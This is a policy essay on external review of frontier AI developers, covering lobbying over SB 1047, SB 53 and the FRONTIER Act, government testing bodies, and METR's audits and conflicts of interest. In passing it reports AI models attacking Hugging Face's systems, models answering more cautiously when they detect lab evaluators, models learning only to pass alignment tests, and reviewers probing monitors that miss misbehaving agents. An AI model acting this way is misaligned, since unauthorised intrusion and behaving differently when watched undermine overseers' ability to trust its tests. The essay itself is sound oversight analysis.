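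Companies have tried weak and strong versions of private oversight. Google announced an outside AI ethics council in March 2019 and abolished it about a week later, after employees protested about one of its members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools, although most of its ethics board had opposed even a limited police trial of armed drones. The board had no power to stop the project, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning. Nine of the twelve did, and Axon paused the project.

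Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts, but not its broader policy recommendations. An AI developer could similarly bind itself not to remove a specified safeguard without a board's consent.

Such a board would also need good information, which Helen Toner says OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. A board with a veto but no access to test logs would be worse than an adviser who could read everything, because it would be approving releases it didn't understand. Even a well-designed private board binds only the company that created it.

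But private reviewers have some advantages over a regulator. They can begin as soon as a company signs a contract, and they can publish things a government would rather keep quiet. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that groups such as METR and Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that campaigns for private verifiers, but he and Hadfield want the government to license these verifiers, so even keen supporters of private review want the government involved.

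### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

OpenAI made the fullest public argument for national rules in 2024, when it opposed California's safety bill SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer complied with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have seen unredacted records, the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the state attorney general could have asked for the full version.

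In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Its best argument was that judging whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and specialists whom federal agencies already employ, and that a state competing for those specialists would leave everyone with less expertise. OpenAI also warned about a "patchwork of state laws" and about engineers leaving California, but it didn't mention the bill's audit requirement.

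Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI hadn't criticized any provision of the bill. He said the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the subject but doubted that it would, and said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress.

A day later, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that the federal efforts OpenAI cited would do nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that Congress could override California's law if it ever did act, so passing the state law in the meantime would do little harm. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, so they are not impartial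 about the company's motives, but this argument doesn't depend on those motives.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. OpenAI's federal alternative lost one of its main supports when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which the company had praised. Trump did so on his first day back in office, five months after the letter.

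OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable. But a company that wants federal oversight can let in a private auditor until that oversight exists, and the letter contains no argument against doing so.

### The audit duty that SB 53 lost

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that mostly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Early versions also required a yearly outside audit, starting in 2030, of whether a developer was following its own plan. According to nomadsvagabonds in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a state assembly committee deleted the audit at the end of August and raised the revenue threshold for covered companies from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the law in September. It requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, if they use any.

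Two and a half weeks before that deletion, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's AI code of practice. OpenAI's published account of the request doesn't mention audits, and there is no public evidence that the request influenced the committee.

The proposal would have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty. The blogger nomadsvagabonds calls this substitution and distinguishes it from harmonization, in which authorities accept the same paperwork but keep their own enforcement powers. OpenAI said its work with CAISI concerned abilities relevant to national security, while SB 53 also covered incident reports and whistleblower protections. OpenAI was right that a state shouldn't test models against classified threats, as the blogger concedes.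 But an auditor wouldn't need classified information to check whether a company followed its own published plan.

### OpenAI asks for more rules

On August 21, 2026, two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require stricter cybersecurity and to make companies monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins to other computer systems. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Since then, its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

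Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told *Fortune* that the extra duties could raise smaller rivals' costs and so protect OpenAI from them. He thought the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI already had the kind of monitoring it was asking the state to require of everyone. Its requests, as *Fortune* describes them, didn't include outside review, so companies would still have been reporting on themselves.

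On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told a roundtable with lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Amodei's principles for a federal law are close to the bill's approach, but they aren't an endorsement of its text. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise of an outside auditor, but a company can keep that promise and still oppose a law that would punish companies for breaking it.

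### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside review. The first is a yearly audit for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer could own a stake in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

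The second applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would judge whether the safety plan was good enough, which is harder than judging whether staff had followed it. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and it would also cover models the company used only internally.

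The bill deals with several of the companies' other objections by setting conditions on access. Auditors and verifiers would be entitled to see unredacted records and speak with staff. But a company could make auditors read material on its premises, stop them from copying it or taking notes, and bind them to confidentiality. It could redact trade secrets and security details from the published audit, but it would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. Anthropic didn't do this when it refused to give a Commons committee the full METR report. The draft is inconsistent about whether officials would see the redacted material. One passage has the company send them only the redacted audit report, while another has it send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

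A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full one. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. This process is a considerable improvement on June's export order, and it gives private findings a way to trigger government action that METR's reports lack.

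The bill leaves verifiers the difficult job of judging whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Northgate's new model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, well below the 500 saved. Many people would still refuse that gamble, while others would think it reckless to give up the medical advances. A verifier can estimate the probability better than most officials could, but it has no special authority to decide whether the gamble is acceptable. Having the Under Secretary approve each verifier's methods in advance helps somewhat, but it would be better for the government to set the limit on acceptable risk itself and let verifiers check whether a company is under it.

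Federal licensing also creates a political risk. An administration that disliked a developer or a verifier's findings could use licenses to reward its friends. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry, but those reports wouldn't protect verifiers from the government.

In exchange, states would lose the power to set their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. The federal act would also probably block a bill, published by the New York State Senate, that would add third-party verifiers to that state's rules. OpenAI has wanted to end the patchwork of state laws since 2024. The exchange is fair if federal review happens, but developers' duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the Under Secretary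 licenses the first one. If an administration never licensed any, the largest developers would face only the yearly audit.

Even with a willing administration, the act's verifiers would take a long time to arrive, whereas METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic didn't have to wait for a law or licensing rules. If the act became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first license followed three months later, companies would have until the end of September 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report could come as late as March 2029. The bill also may not pass. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, and that it went to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none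 of the eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already combines public rules with private reviewers. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to test its model for the most serious risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

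The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for what they publish.

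OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, though he didn't single out the evaluators. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. DeepSeek wasn't among the initial signatories.

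Meta's decision shows that a company can object to regulators' rules as firmly as any has objected to private reviewers. The signatories accepted a public system in which private evaluators do part of the testing. OpenAI asked California to accept the European code in place of state rules when California was about to drop the kind of outside review the code relied on.

| Proposal | Who needs a reviewer | What the reviewer checks | Outcome |
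|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, yearly from 2026 | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025), early version | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's own plan, yearly from 2030 | Law passed without the audit |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories with the most capable models | The model's most serious risks | In use; Meta declined to sign |
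| FRONTIER Act (2026), audit | Developers spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Compliance with the developer's own plan, yearly | No vote by the full House as of mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (2026), verification | Developers spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Whether the plan is good enough, at least every six months | As above |

### Government tests that the public can't read about

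The United States already has government testers, and the companies cooperate with them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the period was shortened after lobbying. Companies that wanted thorough government review in place of private review would presumably have asked for the longer period, but it isn't public who lobbied.

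About a week after the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, who said CAISI would continue to test models internally. OpenAI had called for strengthening CAISI days earlier, which fits its stated preference for federal oversight.

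The testing framework that followed is private as well. Officials reviewed it with selected companies on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that they had no plans to release it. The order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities, which is sensible because a published test is easy to train for and might help attackers. But the framework is also expected to cover confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. Publishing those rules wouldn't teach anyone how to break into systems, and it would show allies and smaller developers how the process works. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent groups on both the left and the right asked the administration to release the framework.

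The framework doesn't bind every competitor, either. It is voluntary, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. That leaves out open models, the kind that most need review before release. The administration did impose one duty in October, when its AI task force told developers to report security incidents. Those reports should give officials a much better view of what goes wrong, but the duty doesn't require an outside check for problems the company missed.

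A government can therefore know a great deal about a model and tell the public almost nothing. Even METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed gave readers a number, a range and a description of what was missing. CAISI has published nothing comparable since officials told it to stop, unless it has quietly resumed.

### Anthropic and the UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more of its findings than CAISI does, and Brundage thinks it has more capacity overall. But the institute tests models before release only if companies volunteer them. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organizations without first giving it to the institute. According to the *Financial Times*, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first major model withheld from the institute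 before launch, although comparable American bodies had received it.

Anthropic didn't publicly explain the decision. The closest it came was its launch announcement, which said that the model was available only to a set of American organizations and that Anthropic was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others at home and abroad (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That doesn't fully explain the decision, because the previous version, Mythos 5, had also been limited to American organizations, and the institute had still been allowed to test it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

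A better explanation emerged on September 24, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also covered the models both companies launched on September 22. A senior official said the aim was to make American systems secure first, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Both accounts could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, but nobody has said so publicly.

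If the White House made its request before September 1, Anthropic's decision is easy to understand. The government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, and defying it again over a British test would have been very risky. If the request came later, Anthropic has given no good reason for refusing. The institute had reported misconduct by Mythos 5 only a few weeks earlier, so some people will suspect that Anthropic was avoiding a critic. There is no evidence of that, but such suspicions can arise when oversight is voluntary.

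Testers can still find faults after a model launches, but the missed test was a chance to find them before customers were using it. Ticong writes that Anthropic had previously given the institute models at several stages of development, along with non-public security information, and had changed its defenses because of what the institute found.

On September 9, while the British government was still answering questions about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised METR, a private evaluator, "wide-ranging access." Whatever Anthropic's reasons for leaving out the institute, they didn't include a belief that public bodies should oversee AI in place of private ones.

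The White House has since relented. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 *Telegraph* report that American developers may again share models with the institute before release. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued during the dispute that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". He is right that being part of a government gave the institute no power over an American company. It depended on Anthropic's goodwill, just as METR does, and also on Washington's.

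### Private reviewers under public rules

A company that wants a regulator can still admit a private reviewer today. METR's presence at Anthropic doesn't stop Congress from passing a law, and its findings could help lawmakers write a better one. The most serious danger is that voluntary review will make a law seem unnecessary. That fear has some basis, since OpenAI asked California to accept voluntary agreements in place of state duties. But legislators can treat a private review as evidence about a company, not as proof of compliance, and they would have less evidence if the company refused the review.

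Private bodies and regulators are good at different things. Private specialists can find out whether a monitoring system misses certain agents, and they can tell the public when officials would rather not. A government can decide how much risk is acceptable, settle disputes over redactions and stop a release. The FRONTIER Act and the European code both divide the work roughly this way, so a company that says it prefers regulation is, at present, mostly asking for private reviewers with a legal right of access.

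A company would have a fair reason to refuse a private reviewer if a regulator were already examining the same models, logs and decisions and publishing its findings. Northgate shouldn't have to prepare the same records for two teams asking the same questions. But no government has offered frontier developers that kind of inspection yet. CAISI has stopped publishing, the British institute has to wait for a company to invite it, and the European code relies on private evaluators for part of the work.

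## Are there competent and independent reviewers to let in?

Governments have no inspectors working inside AI companies, so private reviewers have to do most of the oversight, and some people at the companies doubt that any outsider is good enough. In an online discussion in 2024, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote that he knew of no third party that could perform a strong audit. He called such an audit "a fabricated option" for the time being, meaning a choice that people discuss as though it existed. He added that Anthropic had committed to seeking feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators.

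A member of METR's staff replied that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer at short notice, and that it was understandable for companies to find this annoying. But the staff member said companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for jobs that took less labor, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one observer inside a company. The staff member added that if METR ever had to skip an agreed evaluation for lack of staff, it would expect to say so publicly so that nobody blamed the company.

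OpenAI gave a version of the same reason in November 2026, when researchers criticized the limits on its embedded evaluators. It told NPR that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it hoped to use what it learned to help establish some. Others doubt the reviewers' independence more than their skill. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some AI executives and White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Reviewers who satisfy both concerns are hard to find, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

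### Is there anything to audit yet?

An auditor can only check a claim that is specific enough to be proved false. Cotra argued in September that companies seldom make such claims about loss of control, the danger that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. She thinks their statements are too general to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

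Cotra therefore wants outsiders to do more investigating than auditing. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence in any way that works, and publish as much of it as they can. METR tried to do this in its report on the Hugging Face incident. The report describes METR's methods in an appendix but doesn't include its prompts or code.

Immature science is a weak reason for a company to delay outside review. If nobody can measure the danger well, outsiders need more raw evidence, because they can't rely on a summary score. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes a similar view. It says the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe, but still values evaluations as a way to check what companies say about their models.

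Cotra's argument is also specific to loss of control. Reviewers face several other questions, some of which can be answered without new science.

| Question for the reviewer | What to check against | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff follow the company's safety plan? | The plan itself | Ordinary audit work with records, logs and interviews |
| Do monitors catch misbehaving agents? | The company's claims about its monitors | Reviewers can try to get past them and report what they miss |
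| Can the model help with cyberattacks? | The company's own danger threshold | Usable tests, but expensive, and models outgrow them |
| Would the model resist human control? | Nothing agreed | No settled method |

Some general standards for evaluation are emerging. In July, government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). METR helped with two more standards, according to its *Careers* page. STREAM covers what a test report should disclose, and AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The European code is vaguer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

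OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no agreed standard. But people usually write standards after they have done the work a few times, and OpenAI plans to learn from its pilots. The lack of a standard is a reason to describe exactly what a review covered, not a reason to show a reviewer one training run instead of three.

### Tests that lag behind the models

Outside reviewers face serious practical difficulties. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days with a new model, down from weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits.

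Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it. Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised the problem with one frontier developer, it suggested letting the model look for new flaws on the open internet.

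Models also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be from an AI lab, models answered more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The change is harder to spot in newer models, which no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognized the user, as older models sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

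Apollo Research (2026) cites models' ability to recognize tests as a reason to give evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internals. Whether or not deeper access would solve this problem, companies' own testers face it too. Transluce's result suggests it may even affect them more, if the model can tell that they work at a lab. Test recognition is therefore a reason to distrust every test somewhat, and gives a company no grounds for trusting its own tests over an outsider's.

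Companies could fix some of the other problems quickly, because they decide how long testers have and how many questions testers may ask. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests all seem to arise because companies choose whether to cooperate.

### How reviewers get good at reviewing

When Hatfield-Dodds wrote that nobody could perform a strong audit, he cited *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, a disclaimer in which METR wrote that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR's 2023 work on those models consisted of informal pilots under confidentiality agreements. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the companies had made no formal commitment to consider its findings before release.

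But METR had also written that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI hadn't let it fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, which was better at solving problems than the versions METR saw. The limits companies had placed on METR had thus become evidence that it couldn't do the job.

This is circular, although reviewers can learn some skills without a company's permission by practicing on models whose weights are public. That teaches them how to test a model, but not how a particular company's monitoring works or what its staff do when an alarm goes off. Reviewers can also hire people from AI companies. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR in 2022, according to TIME. In a later appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. Each hire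 from an AI company makes METR more competent, but also gives critics another reason to call it too close to the industry.

Experience with real access seems to have helped METR. In 2024 it said it had not done an audit, but it spent 2026 reviewing risk reports, investigating an incident at OpenAI and measuring how fast Anthropic's research is going. METR also grew during this time, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from access and how much from hiring.

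There is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Gyges notes that METR tells journalists it has about 35 employees. Its team at Anthropic has six members, so putting a similar team in each of six companies would take 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role. That standard would make the shortage far worse, but it seems stricter than necessary for a narrow question such as whether a manager ignored a warning, which reviewers can answer without a chip specialist.

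Money may ease the shortage. METR's *Updates* page says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Hiring and training people will still take time, which is a good reason to phase in any rule that requires every developer to have an embedded team. But the delay gives companies little reason to limit the reviewers they already have, such as the four groups OpenAI considered good enough to invite in.

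OpenAI also relies on outsiders when it wants to reassure the public. In a post on external testing, it wrote that independent evaluations "help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots" and make the risks more transparent. A developer that treats outside testers as competent when they support a launch can't easily call them unqualified when they ask for test logs.

### An unanswered survey question

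METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is a good example of what a competent outsider can add. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic gave METR non-public material, including a draft of an internal review of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

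METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer as negative. METR also thought the report had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's November assessment later examined that kind of acceleration.

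METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because later evidence, some of it from METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. METR also noted that nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

So Anthropic was right about the risk but hadn't shown it. This matters because a company that relies on a bad survey to judge a safe model may rely on the same survey to judge a dangerous one. METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Reviewers who knew the subject and had time to read the report closely could do this without an agreed audit standard.

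Outsiders have also found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

Other reviews have made less difference. METR acknowledged that its 2023 pilots gave the public little assurance. Even when reviewers find something serious, it's often unclear whether anyone acts on it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record that the company had made a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding.

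That figure probably overstates how often companies ignore reviewers, because a company that fixed a fault without announcing it would count as having done nothing. Casper also co-wrote two of the papers that call for more outside access, so he isn't a neutral judge of what counts as significant. But the other results are similar. Of 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, 40 had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action. The number of findings is also evidence that reviewers are competent enough to find faults.

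### Money, marriages and shared offices

Reviewers can be skilled and still go easy on a company that pays them. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes mostly from donations by foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It used to accept some donations from individual employees of AI companies, but now refuses them from employees of frontier developers.

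METR accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and worth a lot of money. The gift is clearly substantial, since a thief used $600,000 worth in March. An evaluator has to run the models to test them, and it would be odd to make a nonprofit pay the company for that. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them partly a subsidy. It could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing how much each company gives and paying for any use that isn't part of a test.

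Gyges also traces a less direct connection between Anthropic's investors and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It once funded the organization that METR grew out of, and it funded a program at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. It's hard to see how such an indirect donor would influence a particular finding, although Anthropic's critics will reasonably want to know about the connection.

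The personal ties are more troubling. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. That rules out a formal overlap but leaves open when he and OpenAI began discussing the position. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. That is true, but it doesn't make the conflicts less serious.

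METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Gyges thinks an ordinary accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR should probably do this, because the review would cost little compared with $71 million and would be useful whatever the result.

Embedded work could create new friendships, too. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks beside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo has the same worry about auditors who go for drinks with staff on Fridays. But he also says auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Both of his points seem right. Replacing part of the team every few months would help, although each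 new member would need time to learn how the company works.

Goodfire, which OpenAI made an embedded assessor in November, is a harder case than METR. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company and that Altman spoke with the startup several times over the summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says they discussed a possible purchase or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

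Goodfire might sell itself to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which gives it a strong incentive not to annoy OpenAI. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has also invested in Goodfire. OpenAI's announcement includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, but disclosure can't do much about an incentive that large. Goodfire may still do excellent research on what happens inside OpenAI's models, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company. The FRONTIER Act's ban on auditors and developers owning stakes in each other would address part of the problem.

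### When the company can end the review

Even a reviewer with no conflicts of interest has to worry about whether the company will invite them back. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

METR has said fairly openly that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its spring pilot with four of them. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information, not approval. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, but METR mentions these omissions as part of its explanation of how that need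 affected the pilot.

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It does not claim to license models or stop releases. Gyges is right if a check must be able to force a company to act, but METR has repeatedly been a check in the weaker sense of telling the public that a company's argument is weak. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after its critical review in May, and METR published an even harsher one in October.

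This is encouraging, but only two or three companies have been tested this way, and nobody outside METR knows what criticism it decided not to publish. A company also takes a bigger risk by dismissing a reviewer it has publicly announced, since journalists would ask why. The silent exit clause in the spring pilot removed that protection.

The worst outcome would be a weak review that the public mistakes for a strong one. The METR employee who answered Hatfield-Dodds in 2024 was already worried about this. METR had published its disclaimer partly because people seemed to believe that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. A company that shares this concern can ask a reviewer to state prominently what the review didn't cover.

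Companies can also make their reviewers more independent. They can sign fixed-term contracts that they can't end because of a finding, let a neutral body choose the reviewers, and pay into a common fund instead of hiring them directly. They can also invite reviewers with different backgrounds, so that they don't all come from one circle of friends. Consultants such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for their clients, though Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations leave out basic questions, such as how often a model writes software with security flaws. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers would certainly be competent, but a company that fears METR might leak its secrets is unlikely to want a rival to see them instead.

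## How do other industries with secrets and hazards handle inspection?

Banks, drug makers and chemical plants can also do serious harm and have secrets that rivals want. They let inspectors in anyway, mostly because the law requires it. If an AI company raises an objection that didn't keep inspectors out of drug factories, it should be able to explain why AI is different, and sometimes it can. AI companies can also fairly cite the leaks, bribes and disasters that have occurred under the older inspectorates.

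### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites bank examiners as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US regulator, keeps a "continuous, on-site presence" at the largest banks, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, writes that the very largest banks have hundreds of examiners and a dozen or more examinations under way at all times. METR has about 35 employees, so it couldn't staff even one team of that size.

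Bank examiners can read loan files, board minutes and internal reports. They can also read a bank's legal advice, because a federal law lets the bank show it to its supervisor without losing privilege against anyone else. No such law covers an AI company that shows legal advice to a private evaluator. National banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding.

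Bank examiners differ from AI evaluators most in their powers. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she said that an AI company's evaluators are much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions. That comparison gives too little weight to the evaluators' right to publish, which bank examiners don't have. Examination reports are secret, and a bank that reveals its own can be breaking the law.

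Secrecy in bank supervision has failed in both of the ways AI companies worry about. A former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took a job at Goldman Sachs and got confidential documents from a friend who still worked at the Fed. Goldman staff used such material in pitches to clients. New York State fined the bank $50 million, and the Federal Reserve (2016) later fined it another $36.3 million. The Federal Reserve (2022) also permanently barred a former Goldman managing director from banking.

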